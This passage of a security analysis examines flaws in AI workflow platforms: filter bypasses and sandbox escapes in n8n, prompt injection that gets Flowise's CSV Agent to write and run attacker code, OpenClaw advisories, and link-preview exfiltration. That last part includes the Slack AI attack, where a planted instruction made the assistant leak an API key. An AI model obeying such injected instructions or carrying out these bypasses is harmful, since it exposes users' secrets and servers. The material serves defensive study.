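By design, the score does not account for any of this. Under the CVSS 3.1 rules, scorers assume that the software is in the vulnerable configuration, so 10.0 describes a server that already has a suitable workflow. The vector in OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026) specifies low attack complexity, no need for an account, changed scope, high impact on confidentiality and integrity, and no impact on availability. These values give an impact score of 5.76 and an exploitability score of 3.89. Multiplying the sum of the two scores by 1.08 gives 10.42, which the formula caps at 10.

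Ni8mare's high integrity rating is debatable. The flaw by itself only reads files, so the rating must include what an attacker can do with a forged login. Rating availability as unharmed is then odd, because an attacker who can run commands can also shut the server down. Scored as a file read alone, with no harm to integrity, the flaw gets 8.6 under the same formula, which is still serious but would have attracted less attention.

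King argued that the vulnerability had attracted too much attention. Horizon3.ai checked its customers' systems and found none that an attacker could exploit, even among those running vulnerable versions. King also searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found about 70,000 n8n servers, of which 76 showed n8n's chat component. More than 76 servers could be exploitable, since the search misses chat pages that Shodan hasn't indexed and forms that return a file directly. But the result suggests that Attias's scenario was rare on the open internet.

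He concluded that a busy security team probably doesn't need to make the patch its top priority. That is sound advice for a team that knows every form on its server. But few teams will when any colleague can publish a new form in an afternoon, and installing the update may well take less time than tracking down every form.

The conditions for exploiting a similar n8n flaw in July 2026 were clearer. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2x35-3fw4-9jr4* (2026), n8n's Send Email node didn't check that the body of a message was text, so the mail library could treat a specially structured value as the path to a file on the server. An attack required an active workflow with a webhook open to anyone, working email credentials, and outside input mapped straight into the message body. The advisory says this isn't a default configuration. Operators can check their workflows for these conditions, which they couldn't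 do from a severity score alone.

### What the estimate of 100,000 servers counts

Attias wrote that Ni8mare affected an estimated 100,000 servers worldwide but did not explain how he reached that number. News reports repeated it, including CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*, which attributed it to Cyera.

Two weeks earlier, Censys' *December 22 Advisory* (2025) had reported a very similar number of "potentially vulnerable" servers, 103,476, but for a different n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613. That count included servers running any version of n8n, even those already patched. Attias's number may have come from it, but this is only a guess, since Attias doesn't cite Censys. When Censys counted servers for Ni8mare itself and included only versions below 1.121.0, it found 26,512.

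The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, got a much higher count. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the foundation found more than 105,000 vulnerable servers out of over 230,000 on the Friday after the disclosure, and about 59,500 later. Some operators had no doubt installed the update in between, but a change in how Shadowserver detected versions could also explain part of the drop.

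These organisations disagree on how many n8n servers there are. King found about 70,000, Censys about 103,000 and Shadowserver 230,000. They may recognise n8n by different signs, count several addresses for one server, or differ in how often they can read its version. None of them checked for a suitable form. The estimate of 100,000 is therefore a plausible count of n8n servers visible on the internet, and possibly of those running an old version. An attacker could have taken over fewer of them, perhaps far fewer, but nobody has measured how many.

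Many servers were out of date partly because their operators had little reason to hurry. Cyera reported the flaw on 9 November 2025. n8n released the fix on 18 November but didn't disclose what it had fixed until 7 January 2026, 50 days later. n8n said it had wanted to let customers update in their own time and to avoid prompting widespread attacks. Attias thought the company had probably been busy with other bugs.

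The case for waiting is weaker for open-source software. Miggo could work out the cause of the flaw from the patch, and anyone else who compared the two versions in November could have done the same. During those 50 days, a careful attacker could have known more about the danger than the operators did. But there was no evidence of exploitation when the news broke, so the delay may have done no harm.

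### Filtering JavaScript inside n8n's own process

Cyera used the Execute Command node for the last step of its attack. Rapid7 reports that on the same day, an independent researcher, Valentin Lobstein, published an exploit that instead used CVE-2025-68613, a sandbox escape. The escape doesn't depend on that node, so it could still work if an operator had switched the node off.

The escape involves n8n's expressions, short pieces of JavaScript that users type into a workflow's settings, for example to put a customer's name into an email. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, explains that n8n runs an expression by passing it to JavaScript's Function constructor, as Flowise did with its settings field. Unlike Flowise's developers, n8n's developers expected users to enter code there and added a filter to check it before it runs.

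Çelik, in *n8n RCE(s)*, describes the filter as he found it, in three layers:

1. n8n replaced dangerous objects with harmless versions. One of these was "process", through which JavaScript code can control the running program.
2. It searched the text for the word "constructor" after a dot, since code can use an object's constructor to create new functions.
3. It parsed the expression into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and compared the names of properties with a list of forbidden ones.

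Çelik got past all three layers with a short function. In JavaScript, an ordinary function can refer to the program's global object, and n8n's global object still held the real "process". The third layer allowed the name "process" because the harmless version was also called that. Through the real "process", he could load the module that starts other programs.

An attacker needs an account with permission to edit workflows. Censys lists GitHub's score of 9.9 for this flaw, while Rapid7 lists the National Vulnerability Database's score of 8.8. The scores of two similar Langflow flaws also differed by 1.1 points, because only one was rated as having a changed scope.

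The first fix made functions of this kind refer to an empty object and added three names to the forbidden list. Çelik bypassed the fix by assembling a forbidden word from fragments while the expression ran, so the complete word never appeared in the syntax tree. He also created his function at run time, which avoided the new rule because it applied only to functions written out in the expression.

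The fragments got through because n8n skipped its run-time check for any part of an expression whose type name ended in "Literal", assuming that a literal is fixed text. But a template literal can contain pieces that JavaScript computes later. n8n then changed the rule to check, at run time, every property name it couldn't read in advance. This was a sounder rule because anything unfamiliar now got a check by default.

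Çelik also found a gap in how destructuring, a shorthand for copying an object's properties into variables, was checked. Separate code inspected these properties, and it still allowed any whose name it couldn't determine.

This last bypass became part of CVE-2026-25049, which n8n fixed in versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2. Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, reached the same result in a different way. n8n's function for checking property names was written to accept only text, using a type declaration in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type each value should have. But TypeScript enforces those declarations only when the program is built, not when it runs, so an attacker could supply a list containing one forbidden word. The list didn't equal the word, so it passed the check, and JavaScript then converted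 it back into the word when it looked up the property. n8n fixed this by checking the type while the program is running.

At least two separate mistakes therefore share one CVE. The Hacker News (2026) reports that n8n credited as many as ten researchers with finding it. Çelik, however, said that CVE-2025-68613 and CVE-2026-25049 could count as a single vulnerability, because the second bypasses the fix for the first.

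Staicu's article is inconsistent about whether exploiting CVE-2026-25049 requires an account. Its subtitle describes the attackers as unauthenticated, but its text describes them as authenticated. The Hacker News quotes the security company SecureLayer7 on an attack that may explain both descriptions. Someone with an account creates a workflow that contains the malicious expression and sets it to run through a webhook that requires no login. Anyone who knows the webhook's address can then trigger the workflow. An attacker who briefly has a stolen login could also use this method to regain access after losing the login.

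### Why the filters kept failing

Nehorai's team at the software company JFrog found another way past the expression filter, CVE-2026-1470, which also scored 9.9. It uses JavaScript's "with" statement, which lets code refer to an object's property by name alone. n8n blocked "constructor" when an expression used it as a property but allowed the name on its own, so an expression could reach the blocked property from inside a "with" block.

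These bypasses all worked because the filter checked how an expression was written, not what it would do. JavaScript offers many ways to write the same action, some of them with rarely used features, and an attacker needs only one that the filter's maintainers failed to anticipate.

New language features can also create ways around a filter. n8n had a similar filter for Python code, which blocked the usual function for fetching an object's attributes by name. Since version 3.10, when an attribute is missing, Python has attached the object to the resulting error. Nehorai combined this with Python's text-formatting feature to get what the blocked function would have returned (CVE-2026-0863). A filter written for an earlier version of Python could have been safe until Python was upgraded.

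Each repair stopped the known exploits, and the switch to checking unfamiliar names by default blocked a whole group of them. Filtering is also practical because a workflow may evaluate an expression for every field of every record, and sending each expression to another process would probably slow it down. But a filter in the main process has no second barrier behind it, so code that gets past it runs with n8n's permissions and in the same process as its secrets.

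### Python, Pyodide and separate processes

N8scape (CVE-2025-68668) is an escape from a different sandbox. n8n's Code node lets users write longer programs, and it ran Python code in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a JavaScript program. Tokarev and Itach (2026) reported in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* that an attacker could break out of Pyodide. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.9. As with expressions, the attacker needed permission to create or edit workflows, and their commands ran with the same privileges as n8n.

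Pyodide can be a reasonable choice in a web browser, which isolates a page's code from the rest of the computer. Python running in Pyodide can call JavaScript, and on a server, without the browser's isolation, that JavaScript may be able to read files and start programs.

eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reports on a talk by Tokarev and another Cyera researcher, Saar Pearl, who found sandbox escapes in seven products that use Pyodide, including n8n. All seven relied on Python-level restrictions, which didn't fully isolate the code from its host. The work led to four CVEs, with scores from 8.3 to 9.9. Depending on the host, an attacker could obtain credentials, source code or signing keys.

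n8n didn't try to repair its Pyodide sandbox. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, a copy of the advisory, describes a replacement that runs ordinary Python in a task runner, a separate process that executes code on n8n's behalf. It was optional from version 1.111.0 and became the default in version 2.0.0, whose release notes, as NewReleases (2025) lists them, include the entry "Make Pyodide unrunnable".

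Running the code in a separate process lets the operating system enforce the boundary. If that process has no access to the credential database or the key, code that escapes the language filter still can't read them. Developers then have to list only what the process may access, which is a much shorter list than the Python tricks they would otherwise have to foresee.

The effect of Nehorai's Python escape (CVE-2026-0863) depends on how the operator has set up n8n's task runner. In "internal" mode, the runner is a separate process on the same machine as n8n, and an attacker who escapes the filter can take over the whole installation. In "external" mode, which n8n recommends, the runner has its own container, with its own files and limited access to the machine. An attacker who escapes the filter is still inside that container and needs another exploit to get out. JFrog scored the vulnerability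 at 8.5, lower than the escape from the expression filter, which puts the attacker directly in n8n's main process.

### What n8n 2.0 changed and what it left in place

Version 2.0.0, released on 8 December 2025, made several of these protections the default. n8n announced that every Code node would run in a task runner, that Code nodes could no longer read environment variables, and that nodes for running arbitrary commands would be off unless an operator enabled them. The release also set a default for the folders that workflows may read files from. Operators can still choose to restore the older behaviour. Langflow took the same approach with automatic login ten months later.

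Blocking access to environment variables matters because an operator may keep n8n's master key in one. The security site BeyondMachines describes attackers using sandbox escapes to read the key from there and decrypt every stored credential.

The change to task runners covered Code nodes but not expressions, which still ran in the main process behind a filter in 2.x versions. CVE-2026-1470 and CVE-2026-25049 both affected 2.x versions. Because the Execute Command node was off by default, an attacker who had forged an administrator's login would have had more use for an expression escape than before.

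A later flaw, CVE-2026-27493 (scored 9.5), let visitors without an account get expressions into n8n. According to BeyondMachines, n8n's Form nodes could evaluate a visitor's input twice, and on the second pass n8n treated text in the right format as an expression. A visitor with a working sandbox escape could then run commands on the server without reading files, forging a login or finding a workflow that returned anything. The expression filter, which until then had mostly restricted people with accounts, was the server's only protection against visitors to a public form.

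The Ni8mare advice was to install n8n 1.121.0 or later, but operators who installed 1.121.0 were still open to sandbox escapes by account holders. n8n fixed one such flaw, CVE-2025-68613, in 1.121.1. Another flaw that let account holders run code, CVE-2026-21877, remained until 1.121.3. Staicu lists ten n8n advisories from 4 February 2026 alone, five of them critical.

In May 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in n8n Platform* (2026) warned of more flaws. Three were prototype pollution flaws, which let an attacker change how unrelated parts of a program behave by altering a template that many JavaScript objects share. They were in an XML library, n8n's XML node and its HTTP Request node. These components are meant to process data, not run users' code, so a task runner for Code nodes wouldn't contain an attack on them. A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-44791, let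 attackers bypass the fix for the XML node flaw.

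## Prompt injection that makes a model write and run harmful code

A person writes the code in an n8n expression or a Langflow component, but some features of AI workflow platforms have a language model write it, so that users can ask in plain English for answers that take a program to compute. This creates another class of flaw, in which an attacker supplies text, the model turns it into code or a command, and the platform runs it. The attacker only needs access to something the model reads, not to a code editor.

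The attacker's text doesn't have to contain code. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions using a database. A visitor asks in ordinary words for everything in the users table, and the model writes the database query that fetches it.

In direct code injection, by contrast, the attacker writes the code and the platform runs it unchanged. Flowise's settings field and Langflow's validation endpoint both allowed this.

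An agent can also do harm by misusing a tool it is allowed to use. In Willison's example, the assistant forwards password-reset messages with an ordinary mail function that works as intended. The model chooses the function and the recipient, but the damage is limited to what the function can do. If the model can write and run its own program, that limit disappears unless the platform imposes one. For example, a model that should compute an average can return a program that opens files.

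The distinction between calling a tool and writing code is less clear when an agent has a tool for running system commands, because the agent calls the tool by writing a command. The developer's intent is still useful for telling the cases apart. Someone who gives an agent a command line has accepted that it may run almost anything, whereas Flowise's developers wanted their CSV Agent to do calculations on a table.

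### How Flowise's CSV Agent ran a stranger's program

A CSV file is a table saved as plain text. Flowise's CSV Agent answers questions about one, such as which region had the highest sales last month. Corgea's *Flowise*, a copy of the project's advisory, shows how version 3.1.1 handled a question:

1. Flowise read the file and loaded Pyodide, the version of Python that n8n also used.
2. It extracted the column names and data types with pandas, a Python library for working with tables.
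3. It put these and the user's question into a prompt that asked the model for Python code.
4. It compared the model's reply with a list of forbidden patterns.
5. If none of the patterns matched, it ran the reply in Pyodide.

This design can handle tables much larger than a model could process, because the model receives only the column headings. The arithmetic is also exact, because a program does it.

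CVE-2026-70477 combines weaknesses in the last three steps. An attacker could word a question so that the model replied with a program the attacker chose. Dre Cura of TrendAI Research, who found the flaw, demonstrated eight ways to write such a program that the list of patterns didn't catch. Most of them disguised a forbidden name or reached it indirectly, much as Çelik had done with n8n's expression filter. Pyodide didn't isolate the program from the operating system, so the program ran with the permissions of the Flowise process.

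The attacker didn't need to log in and only had to be able to send messages to a chatflow (Flowise's term for a conversational workflow) that contained a CSV Agent. The CSV file's column names also go into the prompt, so in principle a file from an outsider could contain the malicious instruction. The advisory describes only attacks through the question.

Flowise had already fixed a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-41264, in version 3.1.0. OSV's *Flowise* reproduces the prompt from the vulnerable version, 3.0.13, which told the model to write only table operations, listed what it must not use, and warned that Flowise would check the code and reject violations. Neither the instructions nor the check was enough. A pattern meant to catch the loading of any module other than pandas or numpy (a library for numerical work) missed a forbidden module loaded on the same line as a permitted one.

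OSV's record of that flaw dates from 21 April 2026. Flowise received the report of CVE-2026-70477 on 23 April, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), published on 4 August, lists 3.1.3 as the fixed version. The Zero Day Initiative released its advisory on 9 September.

The Zero Day Initiative's advisory attributes CVE-2026-70477 to "insufficient input sanitization when using untrusted data to construct an LLM prompt", while the OSV advisory attributes the earlier flaw to the lack of a proper sandbox for the code the model writes. The sandbox explanation is more useful to a developer, because a sandbox can restrict a program whatever prompt produced it, but nobody has a reliable way to sanitize English text so that a model can't take it as an instruction.

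The list of forbidden patterns also failed to block some of pandas' own functions. VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Prompt Injection RCE via CSV Agent* describes how an attacker could use them to send the table's contents elsewhere, make the server contact internal services, or run code. This is hard for any filter to catch, because code that calls pandas functions looks much like what the prompt asks for. The same weakness affected Flowise's agent for Airtable, an online database service. In April, GCVE's *GHSA-F228-CHMX-V6J6* (2026) had described prompt injection leading to code execution in that agent.

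### Four routes to the same Python interpreter

An attacker can also exploit the CSV Agent without persuading a model. Corgea explains that someone with an account can set up a chatflow that uses their own server in place of the model. Flowise sends its prompt to that server, which returns a malicious program. This method has the same CVE number, but it is closer to direct code injection because the attacker writes the code.

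The same component has had at least two other direct code injection flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV_Agent customReadCSV Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one in which a logged-in user supplies text that Flowise runs as Python. The other, CVE-2026-69264, is in the short script that prepares the CSV file. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Flowise had two nearby checks for Python code but applied neither to this script. A user with permission to edit chatflows could plant a specially made file, and any later request from a visitor would run the code.

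| Route | Who writes the Python | What the attacker needs | Could a better model stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious question | The model | Access to the chatflow | Yes, if it always refused |
| A substitute for the model | The attacker | An account that can create chatflows | No |
| The customReadCSV flaw | The attacker | An account | No |
| A malicious CSV file | The attacker | An account that can edit chatflows | No |

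All four routes end with Python code running on the Flowise server, so properly isolating the interpreter should limit the damage from each.

### Scoring an attack that may take several tries

The test program for CVE-2026-70477 doesn't always work. Corgea notes that the malicious question may need several attempts or different wording, depending on the model. Scorers disagree about whether this makes the attack complex.

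GitHub rated the flaw 9.5 under CVSS 4.0, with high attack complexity, according to NVD. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists a score of 9.0 under CVSS 3.1, also with high complexity. The security news site BugsToday reports a Zero Day Initiative score of 9.8, with low complexity, in *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026). The OSV record for the earlier flaw lists complexity as low in its CVSS 3.1 vector and high in its CVSS 4.0 vector.

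Under CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and a model's reply is such a condition. Changing only attack complexity from low to high lowers a 9.8 score to 8.1. That seems too large a reduction for a public chatbot, where the attacker can try again in a few seconds.

### Langflow's Agentic Assistant

The Agentic Assistant flaw in IBM's October 2026 bulletin is CVE-2026-110193, which IBM scored 8.8. The assistant can write code for workflow components, and The Hacker News reports that an attacker with an ordinary account could make it "generate or submit" code that runs operating system commands on the server. Version 1.13.0 fixes the flaw.

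IBM's wording covers two kinds of attack. If the assistant generates the harmful code, the flaw belongs to the same class as CVE-2026-70477. If the assistant only submits code that the attacker wrote, the flaw is direct code injection through the assistant.

How much an attacker gains depends on the operator's settings. If a Langflow server lets every user write custom components, an account holder can already run code without the assistant. The flaw would matter more if the assistant can bypass a setting that reserves custom code for administrators, but IBM hasn't said whether it can.

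### What automated searches have found

Attacks of this kind predate these products. Ma and colleagues give the example of a 2023 vulnerability in a math component of LangChain, a widely used library for building language model applications, that let harmful code written by a model reach a function that executes it.

Tong Liu and colleagues searched for such flaws systematically in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024). Their tool, LLMSmith, analysed source code for paths that lead from a user's input, through a model, to a function that can execute code. It then tried to exploit those paths with prompts. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, it found 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVEs. The study can't show what proportion of applications have such a flaw, because the tool looked for software with a dangerous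 path.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), by Fengyu Liu and colleagues, presents a tool called AgentFuzz. It looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which an attacker's data travels from an entry point to a dangerous operation without an adequate check. In one case from the paper, an application passed the model's reply to a template engine, software that fills in blanks in a prepared text. The engine evaluated any expression in the reply, so an attacker who got the model to write one could run commands on the server.

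A later comparison shows how much such counts depend on the tool. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on Langflow. Their own tool found 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found 3, and Agent Audit, which reads code without running it, found none that they could validate. None of these numbers is the true total for Langflow, and a low count may be due more to the tool than to the software.

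In their main test, Lv and colleagues ran their tool on five open-source programming agents, each with more than 24,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity). The tool proposed an average of 14 possible attack paths per agent and made about 63% of them work, for a total of 44 vulnerabilities. It triggered every one, which is stronger evidence than a code scanner's warnings. But the 44 include path traversal and other flaws besides code injection, and five popular agents can't represent lesser-known ones. The tool also had the agents' full source code and settings, which an outsider attacking a company's private agent would usually lack.

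### What published vulnerability records show

Ma and colleagues compiled a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities, called LiLCVE, and sorted them by whether an exploit needs a model. To find the vulnerabilities, they searched three public databases for the names of components on which a bounty platform accepts reports. Five researchers labelled each vulnerability separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They left unclear cases out of the group of 41 whose exploits need a model.

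Besides the 20 cases in which the software executed code or expressions the model wrote, there were 7 in which the model wrote a database query and 7 in which it chose a tool or filled in the tool's arguments. The remaining 7 came from displaying the model's output unsafely (4) or from mistakes in the code that interprets it (3).

The 41 are 1.4% of the 2,888 records that the researchers reviewed. An earlier dataset that Ma and colleagues discuss has a smaller share, 11 out of 1,229. These percentages describe what researchers have reported in public software, and they don't measure how common the problem is among AI applications. The records cover many libraries that load or train models but never run what a model writes, and a flaw in a company's private chatbot rarely gets a CVE.

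Ma and colleagues also found that 51.2% of the model-dependent flaws were critical, a higher proportion than in either of the two comparison groups. Their abstract gives the differences as 15.5% and 30.3%, but their results section gives 28.8% and 35.1%. Some of the gap may come from the sample, since a bounty platform pays people to look for serious flaws.

### The OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and connects a model to the command line, files, a browser and messaging apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified all 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

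| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the central server that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Carrying out the agent's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates the agent's tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills (add-on instructions) | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
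| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The classification can understate the role of prompt injection because it records where the vulnerable operation was, not how an attack begins. A malicious email could lead the model to write a command that gets past the rules on commands, and the advisory would count in the third row.

Those rules have the same weakness as Flowise's list of patterns. OpenClaw decided whether to run a command by analysing its text, but the text didn't always show what the command would do. For example, some Unix programs accept shortened option names, so a rule that blocked only an option's full name missed the abbreviation.

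Suwansathit and colleagues also describe an exploit chain that misuses a tool to run code without the model writing any. One of the agent's tools accepted a web address for the gateway. If an attacker got the model to supply a hostile server's address, OpenClaw would connect to that server and send it OpenClaw's access token. The attacker could then use the token to add programs to the list of approved commands and run them. Together, the three flaws gave the attacker control of the machine, although the advisories rated them only moderate or high.

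In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 602 OpenClaw advisories by 15 May and recovered the vulnerable code for 446. The most common types were authorisation bypass (77), path traversal (31) and command injection (30), all familiar from ordinary software. Their scanning rules for agents flagged a relevant file for 67% or 75% of the advisories held back for testing, depending on the scanner. Only 6 of the 50 alerts they checked by hand on OpenClaw's current code were real, so an unverified count of alerts would greatly overstate the number of flaws.

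The two studies can't show whether OpenClaw is less safe than other agents, because it became popular very quickly and many researchers examined it at once. An agent with only ten advisories may be safer, or it may have had less scrutiny.

### Whether better-trained models would remove the problem

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried five attack scenarios on seven models in a web application they built for testing, and found that some models followed injected instructions much more readily than others. The attacks were meant to make the server send requests to addresses that the attacker chose. The study deliberately left out attacks that inject code, and because the application was built for the test, the results don't show how many real products are vulnerable. But the results, like the uneven success of the Flowise test program, support the view that training can make an attack less likely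 to succeed.

Reducing an attack's chance of success helps less when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a model writes the harmful program in 1% of attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. If the rate is 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts, which is still feasible for an automated attack on a public chatbot.

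Real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse the same trick every time, which favours the defender, or an attacker may learn from each refusal. Message limits would also help the defender, and thousands of strange questions should be easy to notice in a log. A sufficiently resistant model could make the attack impractical on a well-monitored server, but Flowise's developers can't count on that, because operators choose which model to connect.

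Training has no effect when an account holder replaces the model with a hostile server. It may also fail against the pandas bypass that VulnCheck describes, because loading a table from a web address is normal in data analysis and a model may have no way to detect that the address belongs to an attacker.

Treating model output as untrusted also has drawbacks. Isolation takes work to build, can slow a feature down, and doesn't make the answers correct. The CSV Agent's code has to read the table to be useful, so even in a perfect sandbox it could give a visitor rows that the owner meant to keep private. Still, any platform that runs model-written code at a stranger's request should follow this rule. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reach a compatible conclusion about web attacks, that the application's design creates the vulnerability, while the likelihood of exploitation depends strongly on the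 model.

Training probably matters more when the harmful action is one the agent is allowed to take. A sandbox can block network connections for a table calculation, which doesn't need them, but an email assistant must be able to send email. As Suwansathit and colleagues point out, software that checks such an action finds a legitimate tool call and no sign of the attacker's intent. If the operator can't restrict the tool or ask the owner to approve each message, much depends on whether the model can tell the owner's request from a stranger's.

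## How link previews leak what an agent knows

In a link-preview attack, an agent writes private data into a link and the messaging app sends it out.

In 2023, after building a chatbot for Discord, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described this danger in *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

### From a web page to the attacker's log

Suppose a company has a chatbot in Slack that can read web pages and look up customer records. An attack on it has four steps:

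1. The attacker hides instructions in a web page. An employee asks the chatbot about the page, and the instructions reach the model along with the rest of the text.
2. The model follows them. It writes a reply containing a link to the attacker's site, with private data added to the end of the address.
3. The chatbot's software posts the reply. Slack finds the link and requests the page for a preview.
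4. The attacker's web server records the requested address, and the attacker reads the data in the log.

A link preview can leak data even if the linked page doesn't exist. Rehberger published log entries from 7 April 2023 for six messaging apps. Five of the six got a 404 (page not found), but his server still recorded the requested address. Slack's bot downloads as little of each page as it can, which saves bandwidth but doesn't limit the data sent in the address.

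The attacker doesn't have to know the secret. Rehberger pointed out that the model can search the conversation for passwords, or summarise it and attach the summary to the link. In the demonstration log PromptArmor published in 2026, the address contained a name and an API key.

A user may notice a strange link in the reply, but by then the app has probably fetched it. The user can still revoke a stolen key, which is worth doing quickly.

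Images in web pages and emails can leak data in a similar way, usually through the reader's own browser or mail program.

### Whose machine fetches the link

In Slack, Discord, Telegram and Teams, the request appears to come from the messaging company's servers. Slack describes a robot that responds to links posted in channels. Discord says its Discordbot visits a link when someone shares it, and publishes the IP addresses the bot uses.

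The evidence for Telegram and Teams is less direct. Requests in Rehberger's log carried the names "TelegramBot" and "SkypeUriPreview", and the second also included a Microsoft contact address. These names are weak evidence by themselves, since Signal's requests in the same log carried the name "WhatsApp". But trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* also mentions a Teams preview service at a Microsoft address, which attackers could use as a relay.

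In other apps, such as iMessage and WhatsApp, the sender's side generates the preview, according to MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020). If the sender is an agent whose software generates previews, the preview request should come from the machine running that software.

The difference matters most for egress filtering, which limits the outside addresses that a server may contact. Even if a company allows its agent's server to contact only Slack, a link-preview attack can still leak data, because Slack sends the request to the attacker's site. That request never crosses the company's network, so the company's firewall can't block it and the company's traffic logs don't contain it. An investigator would have to find the link in the chat history. If the agent's own machine fetched the preview, egress filtering could stop the leak.

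Server-side fetching protects users in other ways. Discord delivers linked images through its own servers, which hides the viewer's IP address from the site. Slack does the same, partly to hide referrer information, which can include the names of teams and projects. But this can't remove data from the URL itself, because the app has to request the URL as written to get the right page.

Slack also caches each response for about 30 minutes across all its customers, so posting the same link twice may produce only one request. This hardly hinders an attacker, because links that carry different data have different URLs.

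Some apps request a link before the user sends the message. In Rehberger's log, Telegram and Signal requested longer and longer fragments of one address within a second or two, evidently while he was still typing it. Discord says it visits a link only after someone has shared it.

### How much fits into one address

Suppose a web address can have up to 2,000 characters and the attacker's site name and path take up 40, leaving 1,960 for data. If an API key has 50 characters, one link can carry 39 keys.

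This assumes all the keys have the same length, which lets the attacker tell where each one ends. With a comma between keys, 39 keys would need 1,950 + 38 = 1,988 characters, which is too many, so the link could carry only 38 keys.

Ordinary writing is harder to fit in a web address, which can't contain spaces. The usual replacement for a space takes three characters, although a plus sign often works and takes one. At about six characters per English word, including the space, 1,960 characters hold roughly 330 words. That is short for a conversation but ample for a summary, which the model can write.

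The 2,000-character limit is an example, since real limits vary between apps and servers. A model's copying accuracy may be a tighter limit, because one wrong character makes a stolen key useless and a model copying 39 random strings has many chances to make a mistake.

An attacker could also spread the data over several links. Lan and colleagues tested a version of this with their web-request tool by telling the agent to split a key into four fragments and send each one separately. Averaged over their configurations, at least one request reached the attacker's server in 99% of runs when the agent sent the key whole and in 77% when it had to split the key. Splitting makes each request look less suspicious but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. These percentages don't apply directly to links in a chat.

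### Slack apps and the Slack AI case

Rehberger returned to the subject in 2024 with *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, the Embrace The Red post that prompted Willison's remark about a leak he hadn't thought of before. The post uses Slack apps as its example. By default, Slack previews links in messages from apps as well as from people. When Rehberger posted a link through a simple script, Slack's bot visited his server. He also mentioned that ASCII smuggling, which uses invisible characters, could hide the stolen data from anyone looking at the link.

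The Slack AI attack that PromptArmor reported in August 2024 required the user to click a link. Slack AI, Slack's built-in assistant, answered questions by searching messages in the user's private channels and in every public channel, including those the user had never joined. PromptArmor showed how an attacker with an account in the same workspace could exploit this.

The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Later, a user asked Slack AI for an API key they had saved in a private channel. The search returned both messages, and the model followed the attacker's instruction. It showed the user what looked like an error, with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker.

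The attack would have been hard to trace. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the user's own channel. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, where the link led to a phishing page, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, so users couldn't rely on the citations.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient because the information in one of the videos came from a public channel. It said that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". Public search explains how the attacker's instruction reached the model, but Slack didn't address PromptArmor's main complaint, that a key from a private channel could leave Slack.

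PromptArmor then published its findings. A spokesperson for Salesforce, which owns Slack, told Candid.Technology that the company had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack AI also began reading uploaded files on the day of the report. An outsider without a Slack account might then have been able to attack by getting an employee to upload a PDF containing hidden instructions. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work but hadn't tested it, because it had finished testing before the change.

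The click gave the victim a chance to stop the theft, for example by noticing an unfamiliar site name. Rehberger had already described a version that needed no click, and in 2025 he found that an Anthropic MCP server that let AI agents post to Slack was vulnerable to it. Embrace The Red published an advisory about the server, which Anthropic had released as a reference implementation for other developers to build on and no longer maintained. An agent using the server could read a malicious instruction and post a link, which Slack would then preview.

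The flaw is CVE-2025-34072. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* attributes the request to Slack's preview bots but lists the vulnerability under Anthropic's server, which is where the CVE rules suggest it belongs.

VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and lists all default deployments as affected. The score includes high ratings for harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems. A leaked message doesn't by itself alter or shut down anything, so the scorer was presumably counting what an attacker could do with stolen credentials.

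### PromptArmor's public test

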